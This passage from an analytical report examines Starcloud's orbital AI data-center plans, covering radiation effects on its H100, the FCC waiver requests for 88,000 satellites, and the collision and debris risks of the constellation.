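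Some of Starcloud's claims to be first are too broad. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud was the first to train a model in space, but *Learning in Orbit* (2026) notes that others had already trained models there on weaker, low-power processors. The paper's team trained an image-recognition model on a small Nvidia GPU aboard a CubeSat and used it to point the satellite at the Moon. The team claims the first GPU training on a free-flying spacecraft, which conflicts with Starcloud's record unless the team trained its model before December 2025. According to *SpaceMoE*, the Chinese model Qwen3 was in orbit by November 2025, so Starcloud was not clearly the first to put a language model there either. Starcloud's narrower claim on its web page, that it was the first to train a language model on a spacecraft, is more plausible.

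### How radiation harms chips

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect electronics on the ground from most particles in space. In low Earth orbit, protons trapped by the magnetic field hit chips, especially over the South Atlantic, where the field is weak. Solar storms add more particles. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system are rarer, but some are heavy, fast atomic nuclei that can pass through any shield a satellite could reasonably carry.

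A particle that crosses a chip leaves a trail of electric charge. If enough of it collects in a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset, or bit flip. The damage depends on which bit flips. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If the number is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes it to 0.504, which would hardly affect an answer. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could turn every answer into nonsense until the satellite reloads the model.

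Johnston argued to Sequoia Capital that AI work tolerates bit flips because it is already random. His example was a chatbot that, when asked twice for a poem, writes two different poems of equal quality. He is right that most flips do little harm, but the comparison is loose. A chatbot chooses at random among words that the model rates as likely, while a bad flip corrupts the ratings. The H100 can correct and count single-bit errors in its memory, but errors in its arithmetic circuits are harder to catch. Astronomy (2026) notes that people often cannot confirm that a bit flip has happened.

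If a particle hits the chip's control circuits, the chip can hang until it is restarted. A more dangerous event, called latch-up, causes a short circuit that heats the chip and can destroy it unless the satellite cuts the power quickly.

Radiation also damages chips slowly. Charge builds up in their insulating layers, so over the years the transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the total dose in rads. *Orbital Data Centers Have a Silicon Problem Nobody Is Pricing*, an essay of unknown authorship, calls an orbit at 550 km and moderate inclination "the gentlest neighborhood in space". It estimates a five-year dose of a few thousand rads behind light shielding, which many commercial chips can survive. Bit flips, hangs and latch-ups are still a problem in that orbit.

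Starcloud-1 is in roughly that low-radiation orbit. One chip there can reveal bit flips and crashes within months and give a first idea of how often they happen. It can reveal much less about slow damage, because one year delivers about a fifth of a five-year dose. Starcloud's planned satellites would also face more radiation. They would fly 100 to 350 km higher, where there are more trapped protons, and pass near the poles, where Earth's magnetic field gives less protection against solar and cosmic particles.

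To test the effects of longer-term exposure, the company relies on particle accelerators, which can deliver five years' worth of radiation in 24 hours. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud had done three rounds of tests with protons in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* also describes radiation tests of Google's own chips.) When Sequoia Capital asked whether the tests had turned up anything surprising, Johnston said a few things had, but declined to say what, calling the results "core IP", so outsiders cannot check how the H100 performed.

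### The first year

The H100 itself seems to have worked well. In the Sequoia Capital interview, recorded after the February 2026 application, Johnston said the chip had never had a fault that needed a restart. In a SpaceNews interview published in May, he spoke of "an enormous amount of telemetry" from the GPUs.

Another GPU on board, an Nvidia A6000, failed during launch, according to Blackridge Research's *Starcloud Raises $170 Million Series A to Build Data Centers in Space*. Johnston also said that power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention.

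The satellite was still transmitting on 7 November 2026, a year and more than 5,600 orbits after launch, when Sonik recorded data from it. This shows that its solar panels, batteries and radio worked, but a satellite can keep transmitting after its main computer has failed. Johnston's remarks from the first half of 2026 are the latest known information about the H100. Starcloud is not known to have published the chip's error rates or how many hours it has run.

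The running hours matter because a chip can crash only while it is switched on. If Johnston spoke five months after launch and the H100 had worked for 10% of that time, the upper estimate above, it had run for about 360 hours. A chip that crashed once every 120 hours on average would have a 5% chance of running that long without a crash, so the absence of crashes is good evidence only against rates higher than one every 120 hours.

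On the ground, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. Starcloud-1's H100 could be hundreds of times less reliable than that and still have produced the record Johnston described. It may well be just as reliable, but a few hundred hours on one chip are too few to tell. They are enough to show that an H100 can work in space, which, according to Johnston, critics had said it would not do at all.

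### Many chips, more heat and no repairs

Starcloud-1 carried one H100, so it could not test whether chips can work together in orbit. A data center gets most of its value from chips working together. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) explains that the standard methods for training and serving large models assume chips that sit close together, with fast links that are always on and lose no data. Even inference on a large model takes a group of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the parameters. If one chip in the group hangs, the others have to wait or do without it.

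Its cooling system was also a stopgap. The planned satellites would produce 200 kW of heat continuously, enough to melt a kilogram of wax every second. They would need the large folding radiators described in the previous section, and the company planned to fly its first one on Starcloud-2. Starcloud-1 did test its hardware against harsher temperature cycling than a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would face, because it passes in and out of sunlight about 15 times a day. Repeated heating and cooling can crack solder joints.

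Starcloud does not plan to repair its early satellites, which are meant to last about five years. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that if chips failed even 10% more often in space than on Earth, the extra cost would cancel the savings on energy. If 5% of chips fail each year on the ground, a 10% increase would raise the rate to 5.5%. An operator would need to see about 400 failures to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence, which means running about 8,000 chips for a year. At about 1 kW per chip, they would fill 40 of the 200 kW satellites that Starcloud wants to build.

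## February 2026: what the application asks for

Three months after Starcloud-1 reached orbit, Feilden signed a five-page request to launch up to 88,000 satellites. The request came with a technical form, a list of waiver requests and a report on debris. These documents describe the orbits and radio links in some detail but give very few facts about the satellites.

### The satellites

Starcloud's satellites would share one basic design, with the same size, mass, maneuverability, communications and controls. Only the computing hardware would vary, presumably so that the company could move to newer chips. Each satellite would last five years, so keeping 88,000 in orbit would mean replacing 17,600 a year, or about 48 a day.

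Starcloud said it would choose "lightly used" altitudes between 600 and 850 km, but did not specify which ones. Five of its 50 km shells would fill that range. The altitudes are a compromise, because a higher satellite spends less time in the Earth's shadow and meets less atmospheric drag, but also receives more radiation and is harder for a rocket to reach.

The application's narrative, form and debris report do not give a satellite's dimensions, mass or power. They also omit the number of satellites in each shell and the launch schedule. In other statements, Starcloud has given a figure of 200 kW of computing power per satellite. If all 88,000 satellites had that much, the constellation would have 17.6 GW.

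Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* gives the satellite's average cross-section as 0.221 square metres per kilogram, which allows a rough estimate of its mass. By the company's method, the average cross-section of a satellite made mostly of flat panels is about half the panels' total area. A 200 kW satellite with 1,130 square metres of solar panels and 344 square metres of radiator, the areas worked out earlier, would therefore weigh about 3.3 tonnes. That is 17 kg per kilowatt, half of Turyshev's lowest estimate, so the ratio seems to be based on an unusually light design. All 88,000 satellites would weigh about 290,000 tonnes.

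According to the same report, Starcloud would connect the batteries only to low-power systems, not to the computers. The chips would therefore stop every time a satellite entered the Earth's shadow during the eclipse season. At 600 km, eclipses last up to 20 minutes of a 97-minute orbit, so about a fifth of the satellites would be in shadow at any moment in the worst weeks. The operator would know the times in advance and could move work elsewhere, but the service would fall somewhat short of the "steady, baseload compute" that Starcloud promised the FCC.

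### How a request would reach a satellite

Starcloud's satellites would not normally communicate with the ground. Suppose that someone in Chicago sends a question to a chatbot running on one of them. It would travel like this:

1. The question goes over the internet to a ground station of another company's satellite network, such as Starlink or Amazon Leo, which sends it up by radio.
2. The network passes it by laser from one of its satellites to the next, until it reaches one within range of a Starcloud satellite.
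3. That relay satellite sends the question by laser to the Starcloud satellite, where the chips run the model and write an answer.
4. The answer goes back by laser to the relay network, down by radio to a ground station, and over the internet to Chicago.

The distance varies with the time of day, because all of Starcloud's satellites would fly close to the line between day and night. For a user near the equator at noon or midnight, that line is a quarter of the way round the Earth. Light takes about 36 milliseconds to travel that far at Starlink's altitude. A round trip, including the legs to and from the ground, would take at least 80 milliseconds. A chatbot often takes several seconds to finish an answer, so its users would hardly notice the delay. It would matter more for work such as controlling machines.

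Starcloud named four possible relay networks: Starlink, Amazon Leo, Kepler Communications and TeraWave, which Blue Origin plans to build. It made their use "subject to commercial arrangements", and signed a contract for Starlink laser links later. Using relay networks saves Starcloud from building its own ground stations for customers' data, but leaves it dependent on companies that may also be competitors, such as SpaceX, which owns Starlink and plans its own data-center satellites. If a relay network raised its prices or gave its owner's traffic priority, Starcloud could switch only to another network with compatible lasers and enough spare capacity.

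The narrative describes laser links to other companies' satellites, but none between Starcloud's own. The debris report rules out flying satellites close together, whereas the 2024 white paper proposed packing all the chips within a few hundred meters of one another. These limits may not matter much for inference, because a 200 kW satellite could hold roughly 200 H100-class chips, and storing a trillion-parameter model takes at least 13. Training a large model across many satellites would be much harder, because traffic between chips would have to pass through another company's network. Starcloud did not explain how it would connect the satellites for training.

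### Radio as a backup

Starcloud asked to transmit to the ground at 18.8 to 19.3 GHz and to receive at 28.6 to 29.1 GHz. It would use these frequencies only for tracking the satellites, checking their condition and sending them commands.

Radio is useful here because lasers are hard to aim. A laser beam between satellites is typically about a thousandth of a degree wide, so both satellites have to know where they are and hold very steady, which one that has just left its rocket or has a fault may not be able to do. The radio beams in Starcloud's form are much easier to aim because they are a little under 2 degrees wide, judging by the antenna gain, and the satellite can steer them. A tumbling satellite could still miss. Many satellites also carry an antenna that works in almost any direction for such emergencies, but the form does not list one.

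The company offered to operate "on a non-interference, unprotected basis". It would have to stop transmitting if it interfered with users who have better rights to the band, and could not complain if they interfered with its own signals. These terms are reasonable for an occasional backup, but Starcloud would have no right to a clear channel in an emergency, when it might need one to regain control of a satellite.

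Starcloud also described its radio use as rare, which may be true for any one satellite. But satellites would be most likely to need radio just after launch and at the end of their lives, and on an average day 48 would be launched and 48 retired. If each spent a month on tests and climbing to its final orbit, nearly 1,500 would be at that stage at any time.

### The waiver of the processing round

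The FCC can waive a rule when an applicant shows good cause, usually by arguing that an exception would serve the public better than strict enforcement. Starcloud's *Waiver Requests* asks for three waivers. Much of it closely follows SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* for its own data centers, with the same waivers in the same order, many of the same precedents and some nearly identical sentences.

The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to deny or defer all of them. In its *Comments on Starcloud's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), it argued that Starcloud should first supply enough technical detail for others to assess the risks of the full constellation. The foundation noted that the company had launched one satellite and said the FCC should not assume that safe practices would scale up automatically. It added that the decision would set a precedent for other countries and companies.

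A processing round is meant to stop the first company that applies for a radio band from shutting out the rest. Under the old procedure, described by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)*, the FCC set a cut-off date when it accepted the first application for a band, then considered together all the applications it received by then. Those applicants generally received equal rights to the band and priority over later rounds. Companies that missed the date usually had to wait for the next round.

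Starcloud argued that it would not keep other operators from using the spectrum, because it would use little of it and claim no protection from interference. It also said that waiting would drain its resources without helping those operators. It cited earlier cases, including the FCC's 2016 waiver of the procedure for the satellite phone company Iridium.

This is a good argument for the requested radio band, because a company that must give way to everyone else can hardly monopolize it. But satellites can also emit radio noise by accident, and the American Astronomical Society (2026) opposed any waiver until the FCC had studied the combined effect on radio telescopes.

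On 5 June 2026 the FCC announced a round for frequencies from 10.7 to 30 GHz, which include both of Starcloud's bands, with applications due by 6 July, according to Ex Terra JSC's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators*. Three operators already had conditional licenses that placed them in the new rounds. The FCC could give Starcloud a similar license, though the company is not known to have joined the round.

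### The waiver of the milestones and the bond

Under the rules in force when Starcloud applied, a company had to deploy half of its satellites within six years of receiving a license and all of them within nine. It also had to post a surety bond, which rose from $1 million to $5 million over time. The FCC imposed these requirements to prevent warehousing, in which a company holds rights to spectrum that it does not use.

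To meet these deadlines, Starcloud would need 44,000 satellites in orbit within six years, about three times the number of active satellites in low Earth orbit in April 2026. It would then have three years to add the other 44,000. If it had launched the first half at a steady rate, about 29,000 of those satellites would also reach the end of their five-year lives before the final deadline and need replacing.

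The bond would be small, at most $57 per satellite, or in total 3% of the $170 million that Starcloud raised in March 2026. The other penalty was more serious. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*, a company that missed the six-year deadline generally had its constellation capped permanently at the number of satellites it had deployed.

Starcloud argued that it could not warehouse spectrum to which it claimed no priority. In support, it quoted the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025), a proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In it, the FCC saw "little benefit" in requiring bonds from systems that receive no priority and are unlikely to hinder others. The quotation was fair, but Starcloud was asking for the benefit of rules the FCC had not yet adopted.

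In July 2026 the FCC adopted part 100, which gives companies a choice. Those that join a processing round keep the old deadlines and post a larger bond. Those that stay out get no priority, no bond and much more time. For a constellation of 88,000, the deadlines work out as follows:

| Time after the license | Old rules, or new rules in a processing round | New rules outside a processing round |
|---|---|---|
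| 6 years | 44,000 satellites | None |
| 7 years | No new deadline | 1 satellite |
| 9 years | 88,000 satellites | 8,800 satellites |
| 12 years | No new deadline | 44,000 satellites |
| 14 years | No new deadline | 88,000 satellites |

Starcloud would not move to these rules automatically. *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) explains that applications still pending when part 100 takes effect generally stay under the rules in force when they were filed. At the end of July, the FCC had not yet announced the effective date. Once the new rules apply, though, companies licensed outside a round will no longer need a bond, and Greenberg Traurig expects that most will be able to choose the new deadlines. The new rules therefore include most of what Starcloud wanted as an exception. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that SpaceX's license for its data centers has no bond, and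 *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that its first and last deadlines fall after seven and 14 years.

The Secure World Foundation's position on deadlines is hard to reconcile with its request that the FCC approve the constellation in phases, with clear tests to pass before each expansion. Holding Starcloud to the old milestones for all 88,000 satellites would reward it for launching as fast as possible. The FCC could avoid this conflict by licensing a smaller first group and setting deadlines for that group. In *Bringing Order To Orbit* (2026), Greenberg Traurig notes that the agency has typically authorized complex systems in stages. Starcloud would lose little in its first years, when it could not launch tens of thousands of satellites anyway, though investors might prefer a license for the whole system.

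### $13.1 billion in letters of interest

Bonds and milestones were also meant to discourage companies from seeking approval for satellites they had no credible plan to build. To show that its plans were "not speculative promises", Starcloud cited its funding, the quick launch of its first satellite, and "$13.1B of letters of interest from hyperscale cloud operators", meaning companies that run the largest data centers. It did not name the companies or give the number of letters, the prices or the years covered.

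In a letter of interest, a possible customer typically writes that it would consider buying a product if the seller can deliver it at an acceptable price and quality. The letter usually doesn't commit the customer to buy anything, so a cloud company can sign one at little cost, and may do so to secure an early place in the queue if the technology works. A purchase contract sets the quantity, price and delivery date, and what either side owes if it backs out. Some contracts require the customer to pay even if it doesn't use the service, which makes it much easier for the seller to borrow against them.

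The letters are therefore some evidence that large customers are curious about computing in orbit, but they only weakly suggest that those customers will pay for it. They also don't tie up any of Starcloud's money, unlike the bond it asked the FCC to waive.

Even if they were firm orders, they would cover only a small part of the plan. At the price Forethought used for computing hardware, $25.6 billion per gigawatt, $13.1 billion would buy about 0.5 GW. That is enough for about 2,560 satellites of 200 kW each, or 3% of the constellation, and would leave no money to build or launch them.

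### The waiver for the data form

Applicants must enter their orbits, frequencies and antennas in a standard form called Schedule S, which lets the FCC and other operators check a new system against existing ones. Starcloud asked to be excused from parts of the form. It said that the software would not accept its radio channels and that listing every combination of orbit and antenna would produce an unmanageable amount of data. Instead, it entered one example satellite at 600 km and another at 850 km.

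The complaint about the software is believable, since SpaceX reported a similar fault. Examples from the top and bottom of the range may also be enough to assess radio interference, but they are of little use for working out how crowded an orbit would become. Starcloud entered 2 for both the number of satellites operating at once and the number launched during the license. The software may have limited those entries too, but Starcloud could have listed the planned number of satellites at each altitude in a one-page attachment.

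Some of the other entries on the form do not match the narrative. The form allows each orbit's altitude to vary by 100 km in either direction, which would take satellites as low as 500 km and as high as 950 km. It also allows the inclination to vary by 2 degrees. At 600 km, a satellite whose inclination was off by 2 degrees would drift from a dawn-dusk orbit to a noon-midnight one in about a year.

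The direction of the orbital planes also looks wrong. Starcloud entered 0 degrees for 1 April 2024, the form's reference date. The Sun was then about 10 degrees from the zero point, so a satellite in that plane would cross the equator at about 11:20 and spend roughly a third of each orbit in darkness. The entry should have been about 280 degrees for a 06:00 crossing. Starcloud most likely left a default value, since the narrative is clear about the crossing time, but anyone using the form to study the constellation would put it in the wrong orbit.

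The Secure World Foundation's request for more information is most convincing here. Nobody can properly estimate the collision risk without the missing numbers, which Starcloud could supply before it builds anything. The FCC seems to have had a similar problem with a competitor, judging by the SatNews headline *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026).

### Radio rules for physical effects

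Starcloud's main argument for the waivers is that it would not keep anyone else out. That may be true of the radio band, where satellites can take turns using a frequency, but it is less clear for the orbits. Two satellites cannot be in the same place at the same time, so putting tens of thousands of them in a few thin shells could make those altitudes unattractive to other operators. Secure World Foundation also pointed out that there is no agreed physical measure of what makes an altitude "lightly used".

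A version of the system that used only lasers to communicate might need no FCC license, but it would be just as likely to hit something. The FCC therefore has to avoid conditions so burdensome that a company might be tempted to leave out the backup radio. Without that radio, a satellite whose lasers had failed would be harder to control.

The FCC's authority to regulate anything other than radio is also disputed. On 25 February 2026, three weeks after Starcloud applied, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee (2026) wrote to the FCC's chairman about the proposed licensing rules. They argued that the Communications Act of 1934, written long before spaceflight, gives the agency no clear power over collisions, debris or space traffic. They added that Congress had given authority over launches and reentries to the Department of Transportation and over satellite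 imaging to the Department of Commerce, but had never given the FCC similar authority over safety in orbit.

The letter cited two Supreme Court decisions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear law just because it is permissible. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim powers of great economic and political importance. A company that objected to an FCC condition about debris could cite both in court.

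The letter is not a ruling, and the committee has an interest in the matter because it oversees space policy in the House. The FCC can reply that it must decide whether each license serves the public interest, and that raising the risk of collisions does not. But Perry and Goel note that in its July order the agency described its public-interest review as "not unbounded". The order still requires operators to share data on their satellites' positions, so the FCC did not withdraw from space safety as the committee had wanted.

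The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC for a wider review, including a formal inquiry into very large constellations, with help from other agencies, and a study of how risks add up across a whole system. But according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026), the FCC has since voted to exempt satellite licenses from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

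The Department of Commerce may eventually take over part of the job. It announced in July that it would go ahead with a certificate for new kinds of space activity, such as manufacturing in orbit and servicing satellites, and orbital data centers might qualify. But Perry and Goel describe the scheme as voluntary, so a company that expected difficult questions about its satellites could choose not to apply. They also describe a presumption of approval, with a decision normally due within 120 days.

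## Collision risk and the disposal of dead satellites

Starcloud addresses collisions and debris in a 23-page attachment to its application. The attachment consists mostly of promises, because the company was still designing the satellites. Several of the promises are stricter than the FCC requires for a single satellite, but the risk from each satellite would add up across the 88,000 that Starcloud wants to launch.

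### How a satellite avoids a collision

To help satellites avoid collisions, radars and telescopes on the ground track objects of about 10 cm and larger, and analysts use the measurements to predict each object's path over the next few days. Starcloud says its satellites would also use satellite navigation to determine their own positions. The company would share those positions, their margins of error and any planned maneuvers with other operators and with the 18th Space Defense Squadron, the US military unit that keeps the main public catalog of objects in orbit.

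When two objects are due to pass close to each other, the squadron sends a warning and the operator estimates the chance of a collision. If both objects are much smaller than the uncertainty in their positions, the chance is roughly

P ≈ A / (2π · σ₁ · σ₂) · exp[−½ · (x₁²/σ₁² + x₂²/σ₂²)]

Here A is the combined cross-section of the two objects, x₁ and x₂ are the predicted miss distances in two directions across the line of approach, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties in those directions.

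The chance of a collision depends heavily on the satellite's size. Suppose a small piece of debris is predicted to miss a satellite by 300 metres, with an uncertainty of 100 metres both in that direction and at right angles to it. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) gives a recent Starlink satellite an average cross-section of 37 square metres, so its chance of being hit is about 1 in 150,000. The 200 kW Starcloud satellite estimated earlier would have a cross-section of about 740 square metres and a chance of about 1 in 7,600.

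Starcloud promises to move a satellite whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 100,000, and aims to reduce that chance to 1 in a million or less. NASA recommends acting at 1 in 10,000. An early maneuver can be very gentle. Changing the satellite's speed by 1 cm per second shifts it about 1.3 km along its path twelve hours later. If Starcloud could not reach the other satellite's operator, it would take responsibility for moving, which lowers the risk that both satellites move into each other's path.

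Because the trigger is strict, large satellites would cross it often, and Lewis notes that frequent maneuvers make it harder for everyone else to predict where a satellite will be. Some risk also remains below the trigger. If each of the 88,000 satellites ignored ten close passes a year (an illustrative number) with an average collision risk of 1 in a million, the constellation would average almost one collision a year. Satellites also cannot avoid debris that nobody can track. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) point out in *Averting 'Gravity'* that pieces smaller than 10 cm can still destroy a satellite.

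### Lowering the orbit, and what happens when that fails

At the end of its five-year life, a satellite would use its thrusters to lower its orbit until the atmosphere dragged it down and burned it up. Each satellite would have three propulsion systems that use water as propellant, and it would keep enough water in reserve for the descent.

With 17,600 satellites replaced each year, about 48 would re-enter every day. Lewis assumes that constellation satellites descend at 5 cm per second. At that rate, the descent takes about 110 days from 600 km and 170 days from 850 km, so between 5,300 and 8,100 satellites would be descending at any time. They would pass through the altitudes of Starlink and the two crewed space stations. Starcloud describes its thrusters as high-thrust, which could shorten the descent. It also promises to coordinate with NASA and the Chinese space agency. *Assessing Collision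 Probability in Low-Thrust Deorbit* (2026) concludes that designers should examine the collision risk of a descent as carefully as its efficiency.

Starcloud says that it will successfully dispose of at least 99% of its satellites, and its target is more than 99.9%. If all 88,000 satellites were launched, disposal would fail for 880 of them at a 99% success rate and for 88 at 99.9%.

| | 99% success | 99.9% success |
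|---|---|---|
| Failed disposals per five-year generation | 880 | 88 |
| Failed disposals per year | 176 | About 18 |
| Dead satellites in orbit at any time, if all failed at 850 km | About 2,850 | About 285 |

The last row is a worst case, using Starcloud's estimate that a satellite failing at 850 km would take 16.2 years to fall. Starcloud plans to release its satellites at a lower altitude and test them before raising them, so any that failed early would come down quickly.

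The 99% figure is believable for a competent operator. Lewis cites failure rates of 1.3% for Starlink and 0.3% for OneWeb, another large constellation, and few of the Starlink failures affected a satellite's ability to maneuver or deorbit. A 99.9% success rate would be better than either. Starcloud had no disposal record of its own, since its first satellite was still in orbit in November 2026.

The 16.2-year figure also depends on the satellites being light for their area. Air resistance slows a satellite in proportion to its ratio of area to mass, and Starcloud's calculation uses 0.221 square metres per kilogram. If the satellites had the same area but weighed 34 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's lowest estimate, the ratio would halve and they would take about 33 years to fall.

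Altitude has an even larger effect on how long a dead satellite stays in orbit. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (2025), written for the Rubin Observatory in Chile, states that orbital lifetimes increase sharply above about 700 km. Scaling Starcloud's figure by the density of a standard atmosphere gives less than a year for a dead satellite at 600 km, about three years at 700 km and five years at roughly 740 km. A more active Sun shortens these times by expanding the upper atmosphere, which increases drag.

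### Five years or 25

Starcloud's debris report says that planned disposal will meet the FCC's five-year rule and that a failed satellite will meet NASA's 25-year standard.

Starcloud is bound by the FCC's rule. A satellite that ends its mission below 2,000 km and will make an uncontrolled re-entry must leave orbit as soon as practicable, and within five years at most (Federal Register, 2024). The 25-year limit comes from NASA's own engineering standard and older US government practice. SpaceNews reported in 2022 that NASA was already leading a review of whether 25 years was too long. Meeting NASA's standard does not exempt a company from the FCC's rule, so a satellite that died at 850 km would stay in orbit about 11 years past the five-year limit.

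That would not necessarily put Starcloud in breach of its license. The FCC expects some satellites to fail, and asks applicants to show that disposal will work at least 90% of the time, with a goal of 99% for large systems. Amazon and the satellite operator Telesat had objected that nobody can guarantee a satellite will come down on time, and in July 2026 the FCC clarified in new rules that satellites must be "designed and operated" to come down within five years. In practice, a satellite that fails despite a sound plan has no deadline for coming down.

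Starcloud could avoid most of the problem by staying below about 740 km, where a dead satellite would reenter within the five-year limit without working thrusters. Its operating satellites would get a little less sunlight and need more propellant to hold their altitude.

### Where the documents disagree

Starcloud gives a stronger assurance about re-entry in the application's narrative than its detailed plan supports. In the narrative, it promises "controlled atmospheric re-entry", which normally means steering a satellite to a chosen stretch of empty ocean. In the debris report, it plans for uncontrolled re-entry, in which the satellite comes down wherever drag takes it, and says only that it will attempt a controlled one. Later in the report, Starcloud promises a "controlled deorbit trajectory", but that phrase may just mean a descent under power.

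The report is also unclear about how long a satellite could keep avoiding collisions. One passage says that it will fire its thrusters until re-entry. Others say that Starcloud will remove all stored energy in a "disposal orbit" and refer to collision avoidance "prior to passive disposal". A satellite with drained batteries cannot maneuver. If Starcloud switched its satellites off at, say, 400 km, thousands of large objects a year would fall uncontrolled through busy altitudes.

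The narrative and the debris report also differ on the danger to people on the ground. The narrative says there will be "no calculable risk". In the debris report, Starcloud promises a risk below 1 in 10,000 for each satellite and says no surviving piece will land with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The report's overview says the casualty risk has been confirmed with NASA's debris software, but the report ends with a promise to do a full assessment later. The report also cites a calculation of the risk of colliding with large objects, but then says Starcloud "will assess" that risk, and it gives no result for either.

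The FCC asks whether a satellite contains liquids that would survive as droplets if they leaked, and how long the droplets would last. Starcloud says that its satellites do contain such liquids, but does not say how long the droplets would last. The company may have meant to write that they do not. If the answer is right, the liquid is probably the coolant, since water would evaporate, and a punctured radiator could leave a cloud of droplets in orbit.

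### Small risks, multiplied by 88,000

The FCC sets its limits per satellite. Secure World Foundation argued in its comments that these limits "compound quickly over tens of thousands of satellites", and that a constellation could meet all of them and still be unsafe.

| Risk | Limit for one satellite | 88,000 satellites, all at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an object larger than 10 cm | 1 in 1,000 | 88 collisions |
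| Small debris disables the satellite and prevents disposal | 1 in 100 | 880 satellites |
| Casualty from falling debris | 1 in 10,000 | 8.8 casualties |

The totals are upper limits for one five-year generation of satellites. A satellite that burns up completely poses almost no risk to anyone below, and Starcloud says it will design for that. The burned metal's effect on the upper atmosphere is a separate question. The collision figure needs to be read even more carefully, because the FCC lets applicants count the risk as zero while a satellite can maneuver. Starcloud does this, so nearly all the risk it has to count comes from satellites that have failed.

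Starcloud's limit on small-debris risk is too loose for its own target of 99.9% successful disposal. The company promises that the chance of small debris disabling a satellite and preventing its disposal will be below 1 in 100, but the target requires the chance of failure from all causes together to be below 1 in 1,000. Starcloud would therefore have to keep the risk from small debris at least ten times lower than the limit it has promised, with satellites that carry hundreds of square metres of radiator.

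The satellites' combined risk does not prove that the constellation is too dangerous. A large airline has more accidents than a small one with equally safe flights, but this is not usually seen as a reason for it to have fewer planes. The comparison works fairly well for casualties on the ground but not for collisions in orbit, because each collision leaves fragments that make further collisions more likely, including for operators who had no part in the first.

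The FCC has considered limits for whole constellations. In 2020 it asked for comments on rules about a constellation's total probability of colliding with large objects. It later proposed a 100-year cap on the total time a constellation's failed satellites could spend in orbit, and had already imposed that condition on several constellations, according to Communications Daily's *Space Operators Tar Object-Years Approach on Orbital Debris as 'Simplistic'* (2024). Starcloud's 880 failures, at up to 16.2 years each, could add up to about 14,300 years per generation, and 88 failures could add up to about 1,430. Only the best case, with 99.9% success and every satellite near 600 km, would stay under the cap.

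Satellite companies objected that the measure leaves out most of what makes a collision likely. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the measure "rough but useful" and suggested including each satellite's mass and cross-section. Adding these would be fairer to operators of small satellites but would make Starcloud's numbers look worse. In its July 2026 order, the FCC kept the existing probability limits for individual satellites.

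### A crowded part of the sky

Two of the worst debris events in history happened in or next to Starcloud's chosen range, although some of the altitudes it calls "lightly used" may have few working satellites. In 2007 China destroyed its Fengyun-1C weather satellite in a missile test, scattering more than 3,500 tracked pieces, mainly between 800 and 1,000 km. Gopalan and Honnappa report that about 2,100 are still in orbit. In 2009 the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 hit a working Iridium satellite at about 790 km. About 700 of the 2,300 or more tracked fragments from that collision remain, and *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that the debris spread from 200 to 1,700 km. The eight-tonne European satellite Envisat, a test case in *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification* (2026), drifts out of control at 770 km.

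By a rough calculation, a dead Starcloud satellite at 850 km would have a 0.27% chance of being hit by tracked debris each year. This assumes that the satellite has a cross-section of 740 square metres, that it meets debris at an average of 7.5 km per second, and that a 50 km shell at that altitude contains 500 tracked pieces, about as many as the Fengyun fragments would supply if they were spread evenly over their 200 km band. The satellite's cumulative chance of being hit would exceed the FCC's 1-in-1,000 limit in four or five months and reach about 4% over 16.2 years. If all 880 failures in a generation happened at that altitude, nearly 40 of the satellites would be hit. With 88 failures, about four would be hit. Some of these hits would only punch a hole in a thin panel, and satellites in lower shells would be exposed for much less time.

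Hugh Lewis, a debris specialist at the University of Birmingham, specifically tested Starcloud's constellation, using a model that calculates two critical constellation sizes. Above the lower size, collisions produce fragments faster than drag removes them, until the number of fragments settles at a higher level. Above the upper size, the fragments multiply without limit. Lewis took the total of 87,996 satellites from a technical attachment to the application and ran the model for satellites of several sizes.

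| Satellite assumed | Result for the constellation |
|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 (50 kg and 0.225 m² in Lewis's data) | Above the lower threshold only |
| Twice the mass and area of Starcloud-1 | Just above the runaway threshold |
| A recent Starlink (575 kg, 37 m²) | Above both thresholds |

Most of Lewis's assumptions favor Starcloud. He assumes that there is no old debris and there are no competing satellites, that maneuvers prevent 99% of collisions, and that 99% of satellites are disposed of successfully. He also spreads the satellites over the whole globe, although Starcloud's would be concentrated in orbits along the line between day and night. A 200 kW satellite would have about 20 times the cross-section of the Starlink in his table. It would also be light for its area, which would help a dead one fall sooner, but the Starlink has 14 times Starcloud-1's ratio of area to mass and still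 did worse than Starcloud-1.

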